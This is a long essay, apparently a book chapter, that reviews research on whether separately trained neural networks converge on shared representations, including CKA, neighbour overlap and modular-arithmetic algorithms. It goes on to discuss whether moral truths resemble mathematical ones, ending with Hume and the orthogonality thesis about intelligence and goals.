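The thousand artificial physicists all had the same design and were trained on the same data, so their design may explain as much of their agreement as the physics does. Researchers can make a wider test by comparing networks that different laboratories built for different purposes. Apart from animals, these networks are the nearest things to minds in which anyone can measure agreement. In some ways they are easier to study than animals, because researchers can record every number inside a network while it processes a photograph, or retrain it from scratch with one thing changed.

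A network turns each input into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer until it produces an answer. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. We can compare two networks by looking at relations among inputs, such as whether each network's list for a dog is similar to its list for a wolf. Comparing the two networks' lists number by number doesn't work, because the third number in one has no special connection with the third number in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

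### Two measures of agreement

Suppose networks A and B represent each of six pictures by a single number, so that we can mark the pictures along a line:

| | dog | wolf | car | bus | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| **Network B** | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

*Neighbour overlap* is the share of a picture's *k* nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all the pictures. With *k* = 1 the overlap is 1, the highest possible score, because both networks pair the dog with the wolf, the car with the bus and the rose with the tulip. With *k* = 2 it drops to 0.5 because each picture's second neighbour differs between the networks. The dog's, for instance, is the car in network A and the rose in network B. Unrelated networks would score 0.2 and 0.4 on average, since chance overlap is *k* divided by the number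 of other pictures, which is five.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares all the pictures at once. We first subtract each network's average, which is 10.5 here, from every position. Then we multiply the positions of every two pictures to get their similarity, K. In network A the dog and the wolf get −10.5 × −9.5, or 99.75, while the dog and the tulip, which lie on opposite sides of the centre, get −110.25. (With longer lists, we multiply them number by number and add up the results.) CKA measures how well the two tables of similarities match:

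CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²),

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each picture with itself. It is 1 if one table is just a scaled-up copy of the other and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Here it is about 0.25. The networks agree completely about which pictures form pairs but not about how the pairs lie along the line, so someone who used only one of these measures could get the wrong impression.

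### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks with different training goals, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and sentences as two kinds of shadow of the same world, and they think a network that models either kind well enough will end up modelling the world.

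"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. It also compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. If a vision network places a picture of a bridge close to one of a harbour, a language network with a similar representation should place the two captions close together. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more of these nearest neighbours it shared with the vision networks.

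Huh and colleagues suggest that this agreement arises because the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell day from night can represent just brightness, but one that also has to recognise wolves and read road signs has fewer options. If they are right, an alien with unfamiliar senses might come to represent the world much as we do, provided it could perform enough different tasks. They acknowledge, however, that minds with different senses may never reach identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

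The measured agreement is above chance but small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of networks on 1,024 pictures, with *k* = 10. On average, a picture and its caption therefore shared about 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out two ways in which a score can rise without any real agreement. When a network's lists are long compared with the number of pictures, even random lists get a high CKA. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. More capable networks are usually both wider and deeper, so these two effects could make it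 look as though capability brings agreement.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and find the best match again. After many shuffles they take a threshold that chance beats only about 5 per cent of the time and make it the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

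They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, CKA correlated with the language network's ability at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on distances or the overall arrangement, much like A and B in the example. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

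Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language networks, the correction turned a rising CKA trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. In the Pythia family, it barely changed the trend, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the trend kept the same direction in all four families they tried.

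They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, because the evidence on both sides is fragile. The LLaMA-1 trend comes from only three network sizes. In another model family, scaling the representations in a different standard way reversed the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer.

### How fine is the agreement?

With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. A photograph of a car, for example, might have just one other car in the set. Koepke and colleagues therefore added more pictures, up to 15 million. With more cars in the set, the vision network could reasonably pick one in the same pose, while the language network could reasonably pick a different one whose caption was about the same model. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one neighbour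 in a hundred.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They compare the networks to animals, drawing on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's view that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as the tick's world of warmth or the bat's world of echoes. They also found that the trend Huh and colleagues reported levels off in recent language networks.

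Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter. The ten nearest pictures out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so with a fixed *k* the networks must agree more finely as the set grows. If *k* grows with the set, the overlap stays roughly stable. Koepke and colleagues found this too, so the two groups mostly agree about the facts. Networks that shared one representation would pass even the strict test, and some networks do pass it. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between copies of one language network that started training from different random numbers hardly changed.

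*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for large-scale agreement that doesn't depend on exact distances. It joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. This count rose with capability, even after correction for chance. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little to neighbour overlap.

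### More alike when they are wrong

Networks with similar representations may still reason differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language networks from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They called a problem hard if at most four of fourteen networks solved it and easy if at least ten did. The similarity between the networks' representations, measured by CKA, averaged 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. The representations were therefore more alike on the problems that most networks failed, the opposite of what we would expect if agreement came from getting reality right.

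Usama and Chang also compared untrained networks, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were still random. These networks had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained networks. CKA can mislead here for the reasons Gröger and colleagues give, but neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. All these networks are *transformers*, the standard design for language models, and the design alone seems to make them process inputs in similar ways.

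This means that a high score by itself is poor evidence that two networks have *learned* the same thing. It doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, whose claim is about what happens as trained networks improve. Networks could become less similar early in training and more similar again later.

The similarity was also concentrated in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the network would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A classifier built for one network predicted another's successes 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the classifier used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the answers, depending on the test, so any information the networks share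 about whether their answers are correct has little effect on those answers.

Mathematics was an exception, with an average CKA of 0.89 on easy school problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest there are only a few correct ways to carry, borrow and multiply, so networks that succeed have to work alike. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs an independent test. Researchers have studied the question more directly in small networks that only do arithmetic.

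### Do separately trained networks learn the same arithmetic?

Two networks that give the same answers may not use the same procedure. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three networks to find a given digit of a number in a given base, such as the 7 in "70", which is 91 in base thirteen. The networks scored between 99.5 and 100 per cent on combinations of number and base absent from their training data. To find out whether the networks work alike, researchers have to look inside them, and as the paper's title indicates, a network may represent a quantity without using it in the calculation.

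The best-studied case is clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes how Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned such sums and found that it relied on trigonometry. In effect, it placed the numbers around circles and added their angles. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network can do this with coordinates, using identities such as

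cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that very similar networks often use another procedure, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The halfway point for 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and for 11 and 3 it lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and 7 and 1 are at opposite ends of the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on that line, so the line gives the answer.

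This "Pizza" procedure fails for 10 and 4 because they are directly opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. On a clock with an odd number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and their halfway points are so close to the centre that it is hard to tell which line they are on. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the procedure side by side, which can compensate for this if the copies space the numbers differently.

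Which procedure a network learns depends on details of its design. When experimenters varied the network's width and the strength of its attention (the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input), the learned procedure switched abruptly between Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some networks contain both, but argues for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether the two procedures count as the same depends partly on how much detail we include. Both put numbers on circles and locate their sum, but Clock multiplies coordinates and Pizza averages them.

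Researchers can also misread a network. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that one general procedure covers both clock arithmetic and combining shuffles of a set of objects. Other researchers then examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and concluded that they worked differently. They disagreed even though they could inspect every number in the network, whereas Quine's linguist could only watch what people said and did.

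*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested whether neural networks learn ordinary addition in the same order each time they are trained. Someone who adds 127, 238, 346 and 415 on paper starts with the units, which make 26, writes down 6 and carries 2. The experimenters trained transformers to add four numbers and write the answer backwards, units first, which should suit this method. During training, the networks learned to get the highest digit right first and the units last. The experimenters repeated the training with two other sets of random starting values, keeping the data and design the same, and found the same order with slight differences in timing.

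They then replaced some of the digits in the training data with random ones to see which digits the networks needed in order to learn the others:

- With random hundreds digits, the network struggled to learn the tens and failed to learn the units.
- With random tens digits, it could still learn the units, hundreds and thousands.
- With random units digits, it learned all the higher digits without difficulty.

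So in all the networks, learning the units digit depended on the hundreds digit. When we calculate on paper, the dependence runs the other way, because the hundreds digit depends on what we carry from the lower places.

The order in which a network learns the digits isn't the procedure it ends up using. Because these networks differed only in their random starting numbers, their agreement could come from their shared design and data rather than from anything about addition. Together, these experiments don't support the idea that there is only one way for a network to do arithmetic. But the answers don't depend on the procedure. For example, Clock and Pizza both give 2 for 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock.

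### Several copies of the same newspaper

Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Comparing today's networks has a similar problem, because people wrote the text that language networks learn from and took most of the photographs that vision networks learn from. People also chose what to photograph and wrote captions about what they thought others would find worth mentioning. If a vision network and a language network both separate dogs from cars, they may have found a division in nature or picked up the human habit of making that division.

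The networks also have similar designs. Usama and Chang's untrained networks show how much a shared design can contribute to agreement, and *In-Context Algebra* (2025) mentions another example, in which networks can reach the familiar geometric solutions in arithmetic even if training adjusts only the numbers that encode the inputs and leaves all other weights random.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that networks agree more about common words than about rare ones. The error seems to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often would have about half the error. They take this to mean that the networks are all estimating the same facts about which things have which attributes, and that more examples give better estimates. That may well be true, but word frequency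 depends on what people like to write about. If Atiyah's jellyfish could write, it would write far more about pressure than about dogs, and networks trained on its writing would agree most closely about different things than networks trained on ours.

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) borrows a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs reliably produce a certain state in a mind, but a horse in poor light sometimes produces it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the mind is mistaken about the horse, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, in which case it isn't. Two networks could both have this state and match on every measure, and we still wouldn't know which of the two it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the network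 uses the state for.

Networks might also agree on something that humans can't understand. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction and change a network's behaviour by altering it, but be unable to put it into words. It is an open question whether any such distinctions exist. If several networks shared one, that would count as convergence by every measure discussed here, but it would not be evidence that the networks think like us.

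### A better experiment

A fairer test would use networks trained without human text, photographs or labels. For example, researchers could record a tank of drifting pebbles with several instruments, then train one network to predict the echoes of sound pulses and another to predict changes in pressure and temperature. Hadari and Koberda's isolated communities of AI systems could serve the same purpose if none of them began with human data.

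The researchers would vary the instruments and the designs separately, so that some pairs of networks shared both, some shared one and some shared neither. The designs would have to differ in more than transformer size. One network might get its connections from simulated evolution instead of the usual training method. The researchers would compare every pair with untrained copies and with shuffled data, and measure neighbour overlap at several scales. If agreement fell to the level of the untrained copies when the networks shared neither instrument nor design, their common inheritance would probably explain most of the agreement we see today. If it stayed above that level and grew as the networks got better at predicting, Huh and colleagues would have much stronger evidence than they have now.

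The researchers would also have to change the networks' internal representations. If both networks seemed to represent the number of pebbles, the researchers could change that number from three to four in the echo network and check whether it then predicted the echoes of four pebbles. If it did, that would show that the network used the number, which a similarity score can't show. They could then replace the pebbles with oil droplets that merge and split, and see whether networks that predict well still use a count.

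## Are moral truths like mathematical truths?

The argument from shared knowledge to shared values needs moral truths that capable minds could find by thinking, much as they can find that 91 isn't prime. A network that miscounts drifting pebbles will make bad predictions, and training can use those errors to correct it. It is harder to say what would correct a mind that saw nothing wrong with cruelty. Plato compared knowledge of the good with knowledge of geometry, and philosophers still disagree about how far the comparison holds.

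### The argument from parity

People who doubt that ethics is objective often point out that nobody can see or touch wrongness, that moral arguments start from unproved principles, and that some minds would reject any moral argument. All of this applies to arithmetic too. We can see seven pebbles but not the number 7, every proof starts from axioms, and a mind like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise can accept a proof's premises and still refuse its conclusion. If arithmetic is objective anyway, these features can't show that ethics isn't.

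The philosopher G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that moral disagreements, like wrong sums, could come from early errors. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, quotes his example of a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he began by making 5 + 7 = 25. Nobody doubts arithmetic because of such a mistake. Moore thought it was much harder to convince people of their errors in ethics because the subject is so intricate. Putnam went further in 2004, calling the arguments against realism in ethics and mathematics "virtually identical".

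Philosophers call this a *companions in guilt* argument. A defender of morality replies to an objection by arguing that it would also discredit a subject we are unwilling to give up. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, recommends asking whether the other subject shares the feature that was supposed to discredit morality, and how much we would lose by giving that subject up. Most people would lose a great deal by giving up mathematics, though a stubborn critic can accept the loss. Hartry Field has argued that there are no numbers, so "there is a prime number between 6 and 8" is strictly false, however useful it may be.

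Even a successful argument of this kind only removes a reason for doubt. Astrologers also rely on unproved principles about invisible influences and don't persuade everyone, but this doesn't make astrology as sound as arithmetic.

The parity is also less clear if we ask only about competent reasoners. We can test a reasoner's competence at astronomy by checking its predictions of eclipses, but to test its competence at ethics, we would first have to decide which moral beliefs are true.

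### Reasons to believe

In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo compares morality with something different, our reasons for belief. Philosophers who hold an *error theory* of morality say that moral claims are false because they presuppose reasons that bind us whatever we want, and no such reasons exist. Cuneo replies that evidence seems to give us such reasons. Fossils give a person reason to believe that the Earth is old even if they would rather not believe it. If no reasons bind us whatever we want, then nobody has any reason to believe the error theory.

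Some error theorists accept this and say it does little damage. They think the fossils still make it very probable that the Earth is old, even though nothing obliges anyone to believe it. Cowie quotes David Papineau, who compares judgements about what we ought to believe to judgements about the best move in chess, which don't bind someone who doesn't care about winning. Cuneo's defenders can ask how probable a claim must be before we should believe it. That looks like another question about what we ought to do, and probabilities alone don't answer it.

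Cowie, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, claims that the two main premises of such arguments are in tension. The fossil example suggests how. We can't do without evidence, but evidence may be only a matter of what makes what probable, in which case it isn't much like morality. If we add that evidence gives us binding reasons for belief, it becomes more like morality, but the error theorist can more easily deny this added claim without giving up science. A machine could predict the weather very well by tracking probabilities, and its success wouldn't show that it recognised any binding reasons, moral or otherwise.

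### Disagreement

Moral disagreement seems to go deeper than mathematical disagreement. Everyone who understands the question agrees that 7 is prime, while people have argued for centuries about punishment and the treatment of animals.

Clarke-Doane thinks this compares easy mathematics with hard ethics. In a passage that Cowie quotes, he says he knows of nobody who believes in moral truths but denies that burning babies for fun is wrong. He thinks hard ethics should be compared with hard mathematics, such as the axioms of set theory, where experts also disagree. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Being Realistic About Reasons* (2014) that we discover truths in both subjects by thinking about them in the right way. For mathematics, he gives the axiom that for any two sets there is a set with just those two as members, which he finds obviously true. Clarke-Doane replies that many axioms are not even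 comprehensible to non-experts, let alone obvious.

It is fair to compare moral truths to mathematical truths, but the two fields differ in where disagreements occur. Two mathematicians who disagree about the continuum hypothesis will still agree about every result concerning whole numbers, but two doctors who disagree about whether only consequences matter may also disagree about whether to lie to a patient. Mathematicians can also check each other's proofs from axioms they reject, so they know exactly what is in dispute, while moral principles are rarely precise enough to allow this.

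People also respond differently to the two kinds of deadlock. *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) suggests that if people who argue about ethics were seeking the truth, we might expect them to end up agnostic. Few opponents of the death penalty respond to a long stalemate by suspending judgement, perhaps because a court still has to decide whether to execute someone. Clarke-Doane adds that disputes about new axioms may be practical in a similar way.

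None of this shows that moral questions lack answers, since people also disagree about the age of the Earth. But the near-universal agreement that burning babies is wrong is weak evidence that other minds would agree, because it comes from a single social species whose young are helpless for years.

### Mathematics in science

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman imagined turning a corner and seeing some youths set fire to a cat. We would judge at once that this was wrong. Our upbringing and our sympathy for the cat are enough to explain that judgement, without assuming that the act really was wrong. Physicists, by contrast, constantly use mathematical principles to explain what they observe.

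Paul Horwich argues that ordinary mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than moral ones because our best scientific explanations depend on mathematics. But this can't be how mathematicians normally come to know things. The Greeks proved theorems about ellipses some eighteen centuries before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in them, and much of set theory still has no use in science. Clarke-Doane also doubts that we can separate the mathematical parts of a physical theory from the physical parts clearly enough for Horwich's argument to work. In quantum mechanics, for instance, physicists describe the state of a system as an arrow in an abstract space, and it is hard to say what physical thing the arrow corresponds to.

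In *Debunking Arguments*, a chapter on evolution and ethics, Clarke-Doane distinguishes the justification of our mathematical beliefs from their reliability. If science needs mathematics, that may explain why we are justified in believing it, but not how our beliefs came to be reliable. Their reliability is puzzling if numbers have no effect on anything, including our brains.

Harman's contrast between mathematics and morality still matters for predicting what other minds will believe. If a civilisation's engineers regularly got 7 times 13 wrong, the parts of their bridges wouldn't fit together. But engineers could build excellent bridges with slave labour, and they couldn't learn that slavery was wrong by measuring the bridges.

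### Would evolution have given us these beliefs anyway?

Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

In 2006, Sharon Street developed this kind of thought into an argument against moral realism. Parents who think they ought to care for their children tend to leave more descendants than parents who don't, which explains why the belief is so common without assuming that it is true. Saying that natural selection favoured creatures able to detect moral truths adds nothing to this explanation, because caring for children has the same effect on their survival whether or not it is right. A realist who doesn't say this must hold that selection pushed us towards the moral truths by luck, which Street calls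 "a massive coincidence" in a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes.

Richard Joyce uses similar reasoning to argue that our moral beliefs may be unjustified. He thinks this argument doesn't apply to arithmetic because we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors unless we assume that it is true. Suppose one lion is waiting to the left of a bush and another to the right. A creature that believes 1 + 1 = 2 stays hidden, while one that believes 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten.

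Clarke-Doane replies that the numbers aren't doing any work in this explanation. What matters is that if there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and neither is in both places, then:

*There is a lion x and a different lion y, and every lion to the left or right is either x or y.*

This sentence refers to lions and not to numbers, and it follows by logic alone. The creature would be just as safe behind the bush if there were no such thing as the number 2. Similarly, the parent would have just as many descendants if there were no such thing as moral goodness. (Critics have objected that a truth about lions can't explain why arithmetic helps with cliffs, berries and everything else. Clarke-Doane suggests using a general pattern of which the sentence about lions is one instance.)

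If he is right, evolution explains our belief in numbers no better than it explains our belief in moral truths. But his reply still relies on facts about "one here and another there", which have no moral counterpart. These facts are the same for everyone, and any creature that lives among lions, or anything else that stays separate, does better if it gets them right. Darwin's bee-people would agree with ordinary people about the lions but disagree about whether they have a duty to kill their brothers, and each group's moral belief would suit the way of life that produced it.

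### Was it luck?

Clarke-Doane also questions what the "coincidence" could be. It might be that we would have held the same moral beliefs even if they had been false. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagined two worlds that differ only in that one has an objective morality, and he said that people in both would think and act exactly alike. But if burning babies for fun is wrong, it is presumably wrong in every possible world, so Ruse's world without objective morality is impossible. If we imagine it anyway, we can equally imagine a world in which 1 + 1 is not 2 and people still believe it is.

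The other possibility is that we could easily have ended up with false beliefs. Since basic moral truths couldn't have been different, this would require that our *beliefs* could easily have been different. Yet evolutionary debunkers sometimes suggest that natural selection was bound to give us the moral beliefs we have. If so, and if those beliefs are true, we were never in much danger of having false ones, and the debunkers' account would help the realist.

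This reply seems too easy. Suppose a woman's genes guaranteed that she would believe a certain digit of pi, far beyond any yet calculated, is a 7. If she happens to be right, neither the digit nor her belief could easily have been different, so her belief could not easily have been false. She should still stop trusting it once she learns where it came from. Clarke-Doane himself says it is uncertain whether evidence about the origin of our beliefs can undermine them only by showing that they could have been false in one of these two ways.

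The reply also doesn't support the view that all minds will converge on the same moral beliefs. If natural selection made our moral beliefs inevitable for creatures like us, it may have made quite different ones inevitable for creatures like bees. Realists could show that humans' moral beliefs are justified and still have no reason to expect other minds to share them.

Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) argues that anyone who rejects moral realism because of doubts about how we could know moral truths should reject mathematical realism too. According to the book's Précis, our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral ones to be self-evident, provable or supported by observation, and their evolutionary history doesn't distinguish the two either.

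### Berry's reply

Sharon Berry argues in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt* that people can reasonably accept mathematical realism and reject moral realism. She thinks mathematicians have an advantage because they can choose their subject. If they decided to study the whole numbers without 17, and adjusted addition and multiplication to suit, they would probably find it boring, but they wouldn't be mistaken. On her view, nearly any coherent description of a structure gives mathematicians something to be right about. So we only need to explain how they usually avoid incoherent descriptions, not how they found the one true structure.

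She uses "coherent" in a stronger sense than "free of derivable contradictions." Adding a false claim about whole numbers to Dedekind's description is incoherent in this sense even if no contradiction can be derived from the result, so she can still hold that every arithmetical question has a definite answer.

Berry suggests that people could learn about coherence from everyday things. If an ice cream bar offers three toppings, nine customers can't all choose different combinations, because there are only eight, including no toppings. The same limit applies to coins, planets and poems. Concluding that a ninth combination is impossible is much simpler than proposing a separate law of nature for each case. She admits that we can learn less this way about very large infinite collections, and thinks this fits mathematicians' more limited knowledge of them.

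Moral realists can't use the same solution. Suppose our community says that eating animals is permissible, another says it isn't, and both use "permissible" to guide praise, blame and action. A realist says that at least one community is wrong, not that each is right about its own kind of permissibility. The realist therefore has to explain how we came to pick the right set of actions from all the sets we could coherently have picked.

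This is a better reason to separate the two subjects than disagreement or usefulness in science. Berry doesn't claim it is decisive, since moral realists might find some other explanation of their knowledge. It also depends on a generous view of mathematics, and someone who thinks there is only one true universe of sets has a problem much like the moral realist's.

### What we ought to do, and what to do

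A moral realist could try to copy the mathematicians and say there are many kinds of "ought", each with its own truths. Clarke-Doane thinks this view is easy to defend, because morality concerns properties of people and actions, and many philosophers believe there is a property for every way of sorting things. But he thinks it would leave the most important question unanswered.

Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, begins with Euclid's parallel postulate. Draw two straight lines across a third so that the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. Will the two lines meet on that side if we extend them far enough? In Euclid's geometry they always will, while in hyperbolic geometry some such lines never meet. Once we know this, there is nothing left to discover except which kind of line we were talking about. (Physicists can still ask which geometry fits actual space.)

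Now suppose that a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and we can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Our word "ought" follows the consequences, so we *ought* to divert it. Another community uses "ought\*" in the same way to guide its conduct, but its word follows a strict rule against killing, so we *ought\** not to divert it. Both statements are true, just as the two answers about parallel lines are. Clarke-Doane then argues as follows:

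1. We know that we ought to divert the tram and that we ought\* not to.
2. We still have to decide whether to divert it.
3. An expert on language could confirm that by "ought" we mean ought and not ought\*, but this wouldn't tell us which of them to act on.
4. We might ask what we have most *reason* to do. But there could also be reasons\*, which favour leaving the tram alone, and we would have to decide between reasons and reasons\*.
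5. The same happens with any other moral or evaluative fact we bring in.
6. So no facts settle what to do, not even facts about what we ought to do.

It might help if one of the two properties were more fundamental than the other. But if "fundamental" means closer to basic physics, it has no bearing on whether to kill someone. If it means that we *ought* to be guided by that property, we are back at step 4.

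Clarke-Doane concludes that we should separate realism from objectivity, which people usually treat as one idea. Realism says that there are facts independent of us. Objectivity, as he uses the word, means that a question has only one right answer. If mathematical pluralism is correct, realism holds for the parallel postulate but objectivity doesn't. No fact answers the question of what to do, so realism fails there, but the question is still objective because we can do only one thing, such as divert a tram or leave it alone.

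### Does the question really stay open?

The step from 5 to 6 depends on the logical principle that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add more. Clarke-Doane argues that if "we ought to divert the tram" settled the matter, then adding "we ought\* not to" couldn't unsettle it. But new information can often reopen practical questions that we have settled. One weather forecast can settle whether to take an umbrella until we hear a second forecast that contradicts it. Clarke-Doane admits that the principle doesn't strictly apply here, since a decision is not a statement.

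In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Berry gives another explanation of why the question reopens. Perhaps nobody who fully understands "ought" can accept that they ought to do something without intending to do it, weakness of will aside. When we hear about the other community, we may then start to wonder whether we *really* ought to divert the tram, rather than which of two kinds of "ought" to follow.

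Sarah McGrath raises the possibility that "ought" has no rivals, just as some philosophers think nothing is similar to consciousness without being consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to be guided by what we ought to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help, but doesn't also need to check that helping would be good. Moral facts may therefore be unnecessary for deciding what to do, but a realist can say that the child's danger is what makes it true that we ought to help.

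Matti Eklund imagines a powerful group that introduces the word "right" for whatever behaviour by others serves the group's interests, and teaches everyone to admire such behaviour. There are then objective facts about what is "right", but they have no authority over what anyone should do. Moral realists therefore need moral words to refer to facts that do have this authority. In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund also criticises the way Clarke-Doane presents his challenge to realism and offers a version he considers better.

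Clarke-Doane's least convincing claim is that practical questions are objective. A diner who can order only one dish must choose between soup and salad, but having to choose doesn't make either one the right answer. Berry similarly asks why making a choice should commit us to thinking that it is specially fitting.

Besides, two agents can do different things, even if each can do only one. Two superintelligences, each in charge of its own tram, could agree about every fact, including what we ought and ought\* to do, and one could still divert its tram while the other let it run. If they shared a tram, they would have to bargain or fight over it, but neither would necessarily be mistaken.

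A moral realist can still say that one of them has done wrong, and the other's refusal to listen wouldn't refute this, any more than the Tortoise's stubbornness refutes Euclid. But the realist would need to argue that there is such a truth and that capable minds can discover it. The parity argument doesn't establish either claim, because it shows only that some familiar objections to moral truth would count equally against arithmetic.

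## Must a mind that knows what is right care about it?

Even if there are moral truths and capable minds can discover them, a superintelligence that knew all of them might still not care about them. Similarly, a person can learn exactly when a batsman is out at cricket without caring whether he is out.

### Belief and desire

Hume gave this possibility its classic defence in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he argued that reason can tell us what is true and what will lead to what, but can't move us to act unless we also want something. Someone who believes the last bus leaves at six will go to the bus stop only if they want to catch it. Hume concluded that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on the finger without going against reason, because even a monstrous preference need not rest on a false belief.

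In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has to change what is in the basket, and the detective has to change his list. Later philosophers compared a desire to the shopper's list and a belief to the detective's. The detective could make his list perfectly accurate without wanting anything on it.

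Yudkowsky illustrated the distinction in a 2008 parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. Its creatures think that nothing matters more than building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader gradually notices that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles. Two of their communities once went to war over whether heaps of 1,957 were correct. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, showing that 1,957 is 103 times 19 and therefore not prime.

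An AI could easily become better than the pebble-sorters at telling which heaps they would call correct, and it could explain the rule to them, but it might still have no wish to build any heaps. One commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* observed that we are already in this position. We know that a heap of 8 is incorrect, but none of us plans to devote our life to prime-numbered piles. Another commenter pointed out that if the pebble-sorters programmed an AI to make "correct" heaps, it would see that they meant primes and wouldn't build a heap of 8. That is also true, but the AI's makers gave it the desire, and its intelligence only helps it find out what would satisfy that desire.

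The parable of the pebble-sorters can't settle the matter by itself. Many moral realists think that an act's wrongness gives every mind a reason not to do it, but nobody thinks that every mind has a reason to build a heap because its number of pebbles is prime. The parable shows that we can understand what others care about and remain indifferent, but not that we could be indifferent to everything we might come to know.

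### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis applies Hume's idea to artificial minds. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends.

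The words "more or less" allow a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

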